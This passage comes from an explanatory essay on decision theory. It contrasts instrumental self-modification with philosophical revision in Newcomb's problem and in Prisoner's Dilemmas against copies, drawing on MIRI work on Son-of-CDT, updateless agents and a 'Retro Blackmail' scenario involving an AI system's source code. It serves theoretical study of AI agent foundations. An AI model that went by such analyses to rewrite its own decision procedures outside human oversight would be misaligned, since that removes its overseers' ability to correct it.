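# Two ways of changing one's decision theory: self-modification because it pays, and revision because of argument

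## What it means to change one's decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and preferences. Philosophers have developed several rival theories, which give the same answer for most ordinary choices but different answers in unusual cases, chiefly where somebody has predicted the choice or where an act is evidence of something it does not cause. An agent can move from one theory to another in two quite different ways. It can calculate, using its current theory, that it would do better with a different way of deciding, and modify itself to decide that way. Or it can come to believe that its current theory is wrong.

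### Two routes to one box

Both kinds of change can arise in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor studied the agent, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected one-boxing, and then left. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which her past predictions were right 99% of the time and the agent knows all this.

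| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take an agent whose theory favours two-boxing, and suppose that on the day it nonetheless takes one box. How might it have got there?

Perhaps the agent heard about the game a week early, before the predictor had studied the agent. It saw that she would base her guess on how it makes decisions, and that a reliable one-boxer would very probably find the million. So it rewrote itself into a reliable one-boxer, which is called instrumental self-modification. It never doubted its theory, because the theory recommended the rewrite.

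Or perhaps the agent had no chance to rewrite anything, but read some philosophy, argued with a friend, and concluded that it had been mistaken about what makes a choice rational. This is philosophical revision, and the agent takes one box because it now thinks one-boxing is the right choice. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse, partly because the agent's behavior looks the same in both cases.

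### Three theories

Under all the theories at issue, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Where A is an act, S ranges over the possible states of the world, and U measures how good an outcome is,

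EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S).

P(S | A) is how likely S is, given the news that the agent does A. In effect EDT favours the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it was going to perform. With a 99% accurate predictor, and with dollars standing in for utility, the sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

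So EDT recommends one-boxing, and would do so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. But this recommendation depends on what the agent believes about itself. An agent already certain that it will two-box has no probabilities conditional on one-boxing to evaluate that option with. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a self-aware EDT agent would two-box, because once it knows the beliefs and desires on which the predictor based her prediction, its act gives no further evidence about that prediction. Critics reply that agents often lack such self-knowledge. What follows uses the usual reading, on which EDT recommends one-boxing.

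Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with the probability that a state would obtain if the agent were to act in a certain way:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this formula to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the formula in print in 1978. Several other versions of causal decision theory exist, and they agree about Newcomb's problem. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice can't affect it. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more for any value of p, so the predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

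Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the much newer functional decision theory (FDT) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. An FDT agent compares what the world would be like if that function returned "one box" with what it would be like if the function returned "two boxes". The predictor based her guess on an accurate model of the same function, so in each imagined world her guess changes along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator causes the other to display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, yet it would be strange to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. The agent therefore concludes that the box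 would probably be full if it one-boxed and probably empty if it two-boxed, so it takes one box.

In the predictor case, FDT compares the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, so it can look like EDT under a new name. But the two theories disagree if smoking is harmless and a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. On the standard reading of EDT, an agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does it no harm. An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so the agent has no reason to think its arteries would be different if its decision function returned a different answer.

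FDT offers this combination, but its foundations have a gap. A CDT agent needs a model of what causes what, and there are well-developed methods for building one. An FDT agent needs a model of what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody yet knows how to build such a model in general. Most academic philosophers have not adopted the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz recounts refereeing the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and explains why he thinks the account is wrong and why it has not persuaded many of his colleagues.

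FDT is *updateless*, meaning that an FDT agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of information, whatever it has learned since. This feature comes up repeatedly where agents rewrite themselves. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and this time so does an EDT agent, because its act can no longer be evidence about a box whose contents it can see. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000, because a disposition to leave it is what gets the box filled. It follows the policy that looked best before it saw what the boxes contained.

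### Criterion and procedure

A causal decision theorist can hold that two-boxing is the rational act and still advise people to become one-boxers before the prediction is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position, on which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is not rational. An agent that two-boxes may then have chosen well, even if it should have cultivated the other disposition beforehand.

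The position looks contradictory only if "CDT" names a single thing. Two participants argued at length about what a decision theory is in the comments on *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (Shlegeris, 2019), a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one of them proposed separate labels for two meanings of the term. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is a procedure that outputs only decisions that R_CDT counts as rational. R_CDT is a criterion of right choice, so it is true or false (if such claims are true or false at all), whereas a procedure, such as P_CDT or tossing a coin, is neither. Accepting R_CDT does not commit anyone to running P_CDT. If R_CDT is true, people should do whatever has the best effects, and sometimes that means building an agent that does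 not run P_CDT, or ceasing to run it oneself.

According to this participant, philosophers who argue about CDT are mostly thinking of the criterion, while people who work on AI are mostly thinking of the procedure. William MacAskill had already made a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He argued that CDT and EDT are proposals about which acts are right, so FDT is not their rival if it is advice about which procedure to run.

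The other participant did not accept that FDT's supporters had overlooked the difference between a criterion and a decision procedure. He replied that they also care about the criterion, and that one of their main objections to CDT as a criterion is that, by its own standard, its followers should stop using it. His opponent pointed to utilitarianism. Many philosophers think that, by its standard, people should not reason like utilitarians, but few of them consider it refuted for that reason. Whether a true theory must support its own use is a separate question. The distinction holds either way, because even the claim that the correct criterion and the best procedure must coincide is a claim about two things.

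Self-modification replaces the agent's procedure but can leave its criterion unchanged. The agent that rewrote itself a week early may still believe, after collecting the million, that leaving the $1,000 was irrational. Revision replaces the criterion, and the procedure usually changes with it. But someone newly convinced that two-boxing is right may have bound herself to one-boxing years ago and be unable to undo it.

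The two kinds of change also differ in how much timing matters. Before the predictor studies the agent, a rewrite causally affects her guess, so CDT's calculation now includes the figures it left out at the moment of choice. Becoming a one-boxer is worth $990,000 in expectation, and staying a two-boxer is worth $11,000, so by CDT's own standards the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite. After the predictor has made her guess, the same rewrite can no longer affect the contents of the box, and its value under CDT is minus $1,000. An argument that one-boxing is rational, if sound before the guess, is still sound afterward, although an agent that nobody expected to be convinced may find the box empty.

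Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives examples of such arguments from both sides of Newcomb's problem. One-boxers argue that the agent's only goal is money, and nearly everyone who took one box left with a million. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants to help. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes, so the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend. Two-boxers also reply that passengers in business class are richer than passengers in economy, but flying business class did not make them rich. On this view, one-boxers left with more because they had better options, so their winnings don't show that they chose well.

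The wealth of one-boxers can be a reason for either kind of change, and this is where the two are most easily confused. The CDT agent with a week's notice uses it as a forecast when deciding what kind of agent to become. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as a premise about rationality. They argue that it would be odd if the correct theory were not the one whose followers get more of what they want. A CDT agent can accept the forecast and reject the premise, as many causal decision theorists do. Wei Dai, whose work Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, gave an early statement of the distinction between the two kinds of change.

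The distinction between an agent's criterion of rationality and how it makes decisions does not apply equally well to every agent. A person has opinions about what is rational, and these can stay the same while her habits change. A simple program that computes the CDT formula and acts on the result has no such opinions, so its criterion is only what an observer attributes to it based on what it computes. If the program overwrites that code, the only trace of CDT left in it may be the features of the new code that result from the CDT reasoning behind the change.

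### Successors and fixed points

The procedure that an agent would install in its own place is its *successor*. The successor of a CDT agent is called Son-of-CDT. A *fixed point* is a procedure that an agent using it would keep, given the chance to replace it. A theory is *self-recommending* if it ranks highest when an agent uses it to choose among decision theories. CDT is not self-recommending whenever a predictor has yet to make her guess. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is stable in "fair" problems, meaning roughly those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the payoff depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They admit that they have no precise definition of fairness, so no one can yet prove the claim.

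Self-modification stops when it reaches a decision theory that is a fixed point, but that theory may still be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a silly theory that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent that follows this rule will keep it if offered a choice between "keep" and "replace".

### Four questions

Changes of decision theory vary a good deal, and the same four questions can be put to each.

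1. What changed? It may be the criterion, the procedure, or both. In the opening example the early rewrite changed the procedure, and the philosophical argument changed the criterion and brought the procedure along.

2. By what standard did the agent judge the change? A self-modifying agent uses its old theory, and the replacement has to earn its place by that theory's accounting. A revising agent cannot simply do this, since the old theory is what is in doubt. It has to rely on something else, such as judgements about particular cases or general principles it finds hard to give up. What entitles it to rely on those is less clear.

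3. What trace of the starting theory remains? According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but to go on using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. A successor built on that advice would treat two otherwise identical predictions differently because one came before the rewrite and the other after. Persistence of this kind, in which later behaviour carries features of the starting theory or of the moment of change, is *origin dependence*. A complete revision would leave nothing comparable behind, though an agent may well be wrong about how complete its revision was.

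4. Would agents with different starting theories end in the same place? This is *convergence*, and it comes in a weaker and a stronger form. A CDT agent with a week's notice and an EDT agent with none both take one box, so they converge in what they do, while still disagreeing about why and perhaps about the next problem. Convergence on a theory would require them to agree about the criterion as well. One contributor to the 2019 discussion doubted that there is a single correct criterion to agree on. He compared the situation to voting, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for ranking candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions all at once. If decision theory is like that, two agents could each revise their views with perfect care and stop at different theories, because each gave up a different condition.

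## A causal agent that can rewrite itself before it is copied

Instrumental self-modification is easiest to follow in a program that expects to play a game against its own copy. Soares and Fallenstein, working at MIRI, examined this case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), where they asked whether a machine that starts with a flawed decision theory would fix it without help. Their agent is an idealised follower of CDT that knows all the relevant facts and can calculate the expected utility of every available act. No real program could do this, but the idealisation rules out ignorance and haste as causes of anything that goes wrong.

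### The game and the four steps

The game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other has chosen, and cares only about its own payoff. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the agent's probability that the other player cooperates. The expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting, so a CDT agent defects whatever it believes about the other player. If the other player is an identical, deterministic copy, the copy defects too, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating. As with the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the extra 1 from defecting whatever the other side has done.

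Now give the agent some chances to change its program first.

1. At t=1 the agent may rewrite itself.
2. At t=2 someone copies it.
3. At t=3 each of the two agents may rewrite itself.
4. At t=4 the two agents play the game.

At t=1 only one agent exists, and whatever program it installs will end up in both players. The agent can trace a causal path from its rewrite, through the copying, to the other player's move. If it leaves CDT in place, both players defect and it gets 1. If it installs a program that cooperates, both cooperate and it gets 2. So CDT recommends the rewrite, and the agent should be willing to pay anything less than one unit of utility for it. (The new program must also decline to rewrite itself at t=3, or the gain disappears.)

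A more complicated program would do no better than one that simply cooperates. To get 3, the agent would need one copy to defect while the other cooperates, and identical programs in identical circumstances can't choose differently. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If both players independently cooperate with probability q, each has an expected payoff of 2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)², which simplifies to 1 + q and is highest when q is 1.

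Suppose instead that the agent missed its chance to rewrite itself at t=1. At t=3 it can still make the same change to its code before the same game, but there are now two agents, and neither can affect the other. Each therefore takes as given the probability p that the other will cooperate. Rewriting has an expected value of 2p and not rewriting has an expected value of 2p + 1, so neither agent rewrites itself, both defect, and each gets 1.

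At t=3, the agent may know that the other copy is weighing the same offer with the same program and will give the same answer, but it doesn't count that match as an effect of its own choice. It reasons as if it were an outside programmer who can reach one copy after the copying and wants that copy to do well. Soares and Fallenstein grant that such a programmer should set the copy to defect, because her change really does leave the other copy as it was.

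The result doesn't require perfect copying. If copying errors make the other player do the opposite of the agent 10% of the time, installing cooperation at t=1 has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while continuing to defect has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, the early rewrite has the higher expected payoff whenever the players' moves match more than 75% of the time.

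Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives an example in which a person faces the same situation. A perfectly trustworthy being called Omega announces one morning that it will copy her atom by atom overnight. The next day, she and her 19 copies will each choose between giving every other player $2,000 and taking $5,000. If all 20 give, each ends up with $38,000, and if all 20 take, each gets $5,000. Omega leaves her a short book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. A causal decision theorist who cares nothing for her copies should read the book before she goes to bed, but by the same theory she has no reason to read it the next morning.

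### What the agent installs

A program that cooperates in this one game is a patch, and an agent that expected many such games would need many patches. One general rewrite can replace them all. Let a *policy* be a complete rule for how to act on whatever one later observes. At time t the agent goes through the policies it could install and asks what would happen if it installed each one:

successor at t = the policy π that maximises Σ P(o | do(install π at t)) × U(o).

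Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is how good each one is. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention. The agent represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows that lead into its own act, sets the act directly, and recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream. All other probabilities stay the same. Oesterheld states the same rule for the successor, which should do in any later situation what the agent at time t would have committed itself to doing there.

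The rule has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft that defends FDT and its relatives under the name "logical decision theory" (LDT), imagines a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. Suppose it expects to meet two predictors, each of whom will make her prediction and fill her boxes at 9am. One of them works from a scan of the agent's code taken at 8am, and the other from a scan taken at 6am. Using the 99% accuracy and the payoffs from the opening example, the agent's sums at 7am look like this, with p as its probability that the opaque box will be full:

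| Predictor works from | Value of a one-boxing policy | Value of a two-boxing policy | Agent installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8am scan | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing |
| 6am scan | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Two-boxing |

Suppose a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem can rewrite itself at 7am, between scans at 6am and 8am. The 8am scan will record the rewritten agent, so the agent has its new version one-box when the prediction is based on that scan. The rewrite can't affect the 6am scan or anything the predictor infers from it, so the new version will still two-box when the prediction is based on the earlier scan.

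The predictor with the 6am scan knows just as much about the successor, because she can work out from the old code that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am and what it will write, including the clause that applies to her. So she leaves the opaque box empty, and the successor gets $1,000. If the agent had been disposed to leave the clause out, she would have foreseen that too and put in the million. The agent can know all this at 7am and still write the clause, for the same reason that it turned down cooperation at t=3.

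The resulting program is Son-of-CDT. It treats copies as it treats predictors, so it cooperates with a clone made after 7am and defects against one made before 7am, even though the earlier clone also rewrites itself into the same program at 7am.

The successor also keeps to its policy after bad news. In "counterfactual mugging", a case Oesterheld discusses, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A CDT agent that has seen the coin land tails keeps its $100. A successor that a CDT agent installed beforehand pays, provided that Omega based its prediction on the rewritten agent. If Omega used an older version of the agent, the successor keeps the $100.

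### Causal dependence and the clock

"After 7am" is shorthand for "causally downstream of the rewrite". In the formula, the agent recalculates only what the rewrite can affect, and that excludes many later events. For example, a predictor might scan the agent at 6am and not look at the scan for a year. The rewrite has no effect on her prediction, even though she makes it a year afterwards, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes. Or an identical agent might be playing its half of a Prisoner's Dilemma so far away that no signal from the rewrite could reach it in time. Son-of-CDT defects against that agent, however late in the day the game takes place.

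What the successor should do can depend on which evidence the predictor uses, even if she would make the same prediction about the same program at the same time either way. Suppose she has the 6am scan but also spends the afternoon watching the successor play other games. If she bases her prediction on those games, the successor should one-box, because the way it played resulted from the rewrite. If she bases it only on the scan, the successor should two-box.

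The successor will often be unsure whether the prediction depends on the rewrite, and the payoffs then heavily favour one-boxing. Let r be the probability that it does. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $979,000 if the prediction depends on the rewrite and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, so one-boxing is better whenever r is greater than 1 in 980. Son-of-CDT therefore two-boxes only when it is nearly certain that the prediction doesn't depend on the rewrite.

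### What the rewrite freezes

Soares and Fallenstein explain the difference between t=1 and t=3 with the idea of an *optimization target*. This combines an agent's preferences with its way of constructing counterfactuals, the imagined worlds in which it acts in one way or another. Preferences alone don't determine what to do. At both t=1 and t=3, the agent wants the highest possible payoff for itself and maximises expected utility.

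An ordinary CDT agent, though, constructs new counterfactuals each time it chooses, holding fixed whatever its present act can't affect. It can still change the other player's program at t=1 but not at t=3. The agent's target therefore changes although its preferences don't, which Soares and Fallenstein call drift.

Drift can be expensive. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent that expects a predictor's visit pays an assistant $100 to stand nearby with a gun and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. Later, with the boxes in front of it, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay the assistant another $100 to leave. It pays, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw all of this and left the opaque box empty. It then takes both boxes and ends up with $800. Rewriting itself would have been better than hiring the assistant, because there would no longer have been a CDT agent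 to pay the assistant to leave.

The rewrite fixes the moment from which the agent evaluates its options. Son-of-CDT has its parent's preferences and still ranks policies by their causal consequences, but at noon, or ten years later, it still looks for the policy that would have been best to install at 7am. Soares and Fallenstein describe the remedy for drift as an updateless variant of CDT. Such a program can run on an ordinary causal graph, so it avoids the gap in FDT's foundations. Its behavior resembles FDT's, but only for predictions and copies that depend on the rewrite.

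Given another chance to rewrite itself, Son-of-CDT would keep 7am as its cutoff. It judges policies from the standpoint of 7am, and its current policy is the best by that standard, so the policy is a fixed point. Any agents it builds will inherit the same cutoff. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment when the CDT agent produced the code as one of "magical significance" for the successor. Two CDT agents with identical preferences can therefore end up with permanently different policies. If one could rewrite itself at 7am and the other only at noon, and a predictor scanned both at 9am, the first would take one box and the second would take two. Neither would ever see a reason to adopt the other's policy. Soares and Fallenstein think the exception for the past is dangerous, since anyone who kept a copy of the agent's original code could use it for blackmail.

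### CDT throughout

The agent never concludes that CDT is false. It uses CDT's formula to evaluate possible changes to its own program, and some other program gets a higher value than its current one. If the agent came to doubt CDT, it would also have to doubt the calculation that led it to rewrite itself.

Causal decision theorists made the same point about people before anyone put it in terms of source code. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Simon Burgess with explaining that CDT recommends paying for the opportunity to precommit. Burgess says an agent should commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor has gathered her information, and take both boxes if it has missed that chance.

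Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the situation to the toxin puzzle, in which someone wins a prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she drinks it. He argues that both puzzles show that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. Humans find it hard to intend an act when they know they will have no reason to do it. A program that can edit itself doesn't have this difficulty, because it can program itself to perform the act.

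Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, holds that the successor merely takes one box rather than choosing it. Like Burgess, he accepts that an agent should bind itself before the prediction if it can. But in his view, this kind of binding turns the agent's future self into an automaton that executes a plan without deciding anything.

This fits a program with a single hard-wired move better than it fits Son-of-CDT. Son-of-CDT has to work out what the predictor knew, how she came to know it, and whether r is above 1 in 980, which looks a lot like deciding. A defender of Schwarz could answer that Son-of-CDT is only working out what the plan requires, and that the plan was settled at 7am. Either way, the reasons that justify the act to a causal decision theorist are the parent's.

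### The dispute over Son-of-CDT

Arbital describes Son-of-CDT as applying LDT to correlations formed after 7am and CDT to those formed before. The page presents this only as its own side's view of the algorithm, and some have objected to it.

The main objection starts with a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It can keep control, hand over to the split successor that Arbital describes, or hand over to a full LDT agent. The full LDT agent would one-box even against predictors who had studied only the parent. Such agents usually get the million dollars, which would buy many paperclips. CDT tells an agent to do whatever causes the best results. According to the objection, the CDT agent would therefore create the full LDT agent, which would give 7am no special importance.

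This objection uses "causes" in a sense that CDT doesn't allow. If the predictor worked from the 6am scan, creating a one-boxer doesn't cause the box to be full, so the CDT agent gives the full LDT successor no credit for the million and counts the $1,000 it would forgo as a loss. CDT also judges handing over control as it would any other act, even though that act takes place inside the agent's own head. If CDT favoured building a one-boxer to face a prediction the agent could no longer influence, it would also have to favour the agent one-boxing in person, which it doesn't.

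I think the reply succeeds against the objection as stated. The objection is right about a different game, in which starting up a successor makes the predictor issue a new prediction and refill the box, so the million is an effect of the handover. But the split successor would one-box in that game too, because the new prediction depends on the rewrite.

The result also depends on the agent's options. Arbital's split successor does better partly because the agent can write an exception clause. Suppose the agent could only keep CDT or adopt FDT whole. Adopting FDT would gain it $979,000 in each Newcomb problem where the prediction depended on the rewrite and lose it $1,000 in each one where it didn't. The agent would adopt FDT unless it expected more than 979 problems of the second kind for each one of the first. An agent with cruder tools for editing itself could thus end up with a successor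 that ignores whether a prediction depended on the rewrite, which the original agent would regard as a small defect it had no way to fix.

Son-of-CDT is also hard to describe briefly because the agent installs whatever program has the best effects, and some of those effects may have nothing to do with how the program chooses in the problem at hand. Arbital imagines a being that fills the box only for agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A CDT agent that expected this being to inspect its successor, and expected little else to happen, would install the alphabetical rule.

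Schwarz has an example that looks less contrived, called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon puts in the million only if she has predicted that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Suppose both predictors are always right, and the agent expects to meet each of them once. A successor that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. A successor that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000 there and $1,001,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. The two-boxer finishes $1,000 ahead, so the CDT agent would install the two-boxer, even though both predictions depend on the rewrite.

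Arbital claims that the agent needn't know in advance which Newcomb-like problems its successor will face. That is true as long as no one rewards or punishes the successor in one problem for what it would do in another. The short description "LDT about correlations formed after 7am" may still be correct in a case with Schwarz's demon, because LDT as Arbital formulates it chooses whole policies at once and could take the demon into account. But then we can no longer tell from that description whether the successor takes one box or two.

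Supporters of FDT may object that Newcomb's Revenge is unfair. Schwarz replies that the original Newcomb problem favours one disposition in the same way. A CDT agent choosing its successor doesn't need to settle whether either problem is fair, since it only needs to estimate how often it will meet each predictor.

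## Blackmail by someone who holds the agent's original code

When a causal agent replaces itself with a new program, that program still takes both boxes if the predictor worked from the old code. This costs it money only if it meets such a predictor, which most agents might never do. But someone who has the old code can create the situation on purpose. Soares and Fallenstein constructed such a case, called Retro Blackmail, to show that a machine that started out with CDT would not fix this fault by itself.

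### The threat

A wealthy AI system faces a researcher who has a copy of its original source code. He also has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once he releases it, the system can deactivate it only by paying him $100 million. The researcher is honest about all this but cautious, so he will release the virus only if he becomes confident that the system will pay. For simplicity, suppose that his predictions from the code are always right.

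After the researcher gets the code, but before he decides what to do with the virus, the system has a chance to rewrite itself. It knows the whole situation. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict how the system will use it. The obvious rewrite is a patch that makes the system refuse all such demands.

The researcher can work out from the original code whether the program would install the patch. If it would, he sees that releasing the virus would cost him $150 million and bring in nothing, so he doesn't release it, and the system loses nothing. If it wouldn't, he releases the virus, and the system pays him $100 million because by then refusing would cost more.

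### Why CDT refuses the patch

A CDT agent evaluates the patch by its effects. The researcher already has his copy of the code, and nothing the agent now does to itself can change what that copy contains. So the agent treats his conclusion as a fact that it doesn't know and can't influence:

| | Researcher concludes that the program would install the patch | Researcher concludes that the program would leave it out |
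|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | No virus: $0 | Virus, and the agent refuses: −$150 million |
| Agent leaves it out | No virus: $0 | Virus, and the agent pays: −$100 million |

If the researcher expects a refusal, the patch makes no difference. If he expects payment, the patch costs the agent an extra $50 million. Let q be the agent's probability that the researcher expects payment. In millions of dollars, the expected value is −150q with the patch and −100q without it, so leaving it out is better by 50q.

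The agent can then work out q. It has just found that CDT favours leaving the patch out, and the researcher is studying a CDT program that faces the same choice. He will therefore conclude that the program leaves the patch out, so q is close to 1. The agent now expects him to release the virus and expects to pay $100 million, but it still finds that the patch would make matters worse.

If the researcher is always right, the agent can't do the opposite of what he predicts, which rules out two of the four cells in the table. In the remaining two, the agent loses nothing if it installs the patch and $100 million if it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to choose between those two outcomes, reasoning that the program the researcher holds will make the same choice about the patch as it does. A CDT agent can believe this too, but it doesn't count the other program's choice as an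 effect of its own choice.

### Paying to keep the patch out

Suppose the patch will go in unless the agent pays to prevent it. If q is 1, the agent expects the patch to cost it $50 million, so it should pay any amount below that. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. They note in a footnote that the amount depends on how likely the agent thinks its simulated copy is to avoid the patch. The $49 million figure assumes a probability of 1, which is consistent under some ways of constructing the causal graph. If the probability were one half, the agent would pay no more than $25 million.

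"Consistently" matters here because the agent's belief has to fit what it does. An agent that is certain its copy will avoid the patch avoids the patch itself, so its belief turns out to be true. An agent that is certain its copy will install the patch expects to do equally well either way, so it could install the patch too. But the slightest doubt about the copy would make it prefer to leave the patch out.

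An agent that pays $49 million to keep the patch out and then pays the researcher $100 million loses $149 million, only $1 million less than the virus would have cost it. An agent with the same preferences whose program would have installed the patch loses nothing.

An agent is sometimes right to resist the patch. Suppose an engineer decides on her own to install it, and the researcher can't tell from the original code that she will. He expects payment and releases the virus, and the patched agent loses $150 million. If the agent could have paid her $49 million to stop, it would have been right to do so. The dispute is about cases where the decision to install the patch comes from the code the researcher is reading.

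Many causal decision theorists would say that the agent chooses rationally even then, for the same reasons they defend two-boxing. This defence is as good here as in Newcomb's problem, but it concerns only whether the choice is rational. The agent still ends up $100 million poorer than one with the same goals and a different program.

### Which version of the code

In the ordinary version of the case, which Soares and Fallenstein call Counterfactual Blackmail, the sums are the same but the researcher doesn't depend on a copy from before the rewrite. Suppose a CDT agent learns that the researcher is about to steal its current code. If it installs the patch now, the stolen copy will contain the patch, which will cause him to expect a refusal. The patch then saves the agent $100 million, so the agent should pay up to that amount to install it. Once the researcher has the old code, the agent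 should pay up to $50 million to prevent the same patch from being installed.

The version of the code that the researcher steals matters more than the date of the theft. Suppose somebody archived the agent's program on the day it first ran, and the researcher will steal that archive next year. A patch installed today won't be in the archive, so CDT already counts it as useless or worse. Soares and Fallenstein therefore hold that an agent that started out with CDT would refuse the patch at any time after its inception, even before the researcher has seen its original code.

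The updateless variant of CDT that such an agent would install refuses to pay in the ordinary version, because refusing is the policy that causes the best results. But it does no better in Retro Blackmail, where it pays because it still measures results by what its policy could cause.

An agent may be unsure which version of its code the researcher has. Let r be the probability that the code he reads will include any patch the agent installs, and suppose that if it doesn't, he will certainly expect payment. In millions of dollars, installing the patch is worth −150(1 − r), and leaving it out is worth −100. The patch is therefore worth installing if r is greater than one third, a much higher threshold than the 1 in 980 in Newcomb's problem. The researcher can raise the threshold by asking for less. If he wanted $15 million, r would have to be above nine tenths.

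How he makes his prediction could matter too. If he runs the original program in full, with simulated surroundings, the agent can't be sure it isn't the program he is running. If it is, its choice about the patch does cause his decision. An agent that gave this a probability of one half, and cared about the real system's money, would install the patch, since one half is more than one third. But the researcher could instead read the code, recognise CDT's formula, and work out what follows without running anything.

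By contrast, an agent that starts with a different theory may not need the patch at all. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) that searches for mathematical proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each one. The best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent can't prove that a policy of paying leads to that, because the researcher would then release the virus. It can prove that a policy of refusing does, because any copy he studies would also refuse. So it refuses, even if it never had a chance to rewrite itself. No computer could run this procedure in full, because it would have to determine in every case whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a partial definition of the best policy and point out that it fails in other problems.

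### A rival that wants $9.99 out of $10

The same weakness can appear in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1, because it would get nothing by refusing.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a CDT agent that proposes how to split $10 with a responder that follows LDT (FDT or one of its relatives). Each can predict the other. The proposer considers every offer from $1 to $9 and predicts that the responder would reject anything below $9. The CDT agent treats this as a fact that its offer can't change, so it offers $9 and keeps $1 rather than get nothing. If the players can divide the money into cents, the responder can hold out for $9.99.

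A CDT agent that expected to meet such a responder might try to rewrite itself first. In 2018 Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, argued about whether this would work. Cohen thought a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would almost certainly produce a good outcome, partly because he would also trust any program it handed control to. He asked whether an agent that could freely modify itself couldn't replace itself with something unexploitable before any rival arrived.

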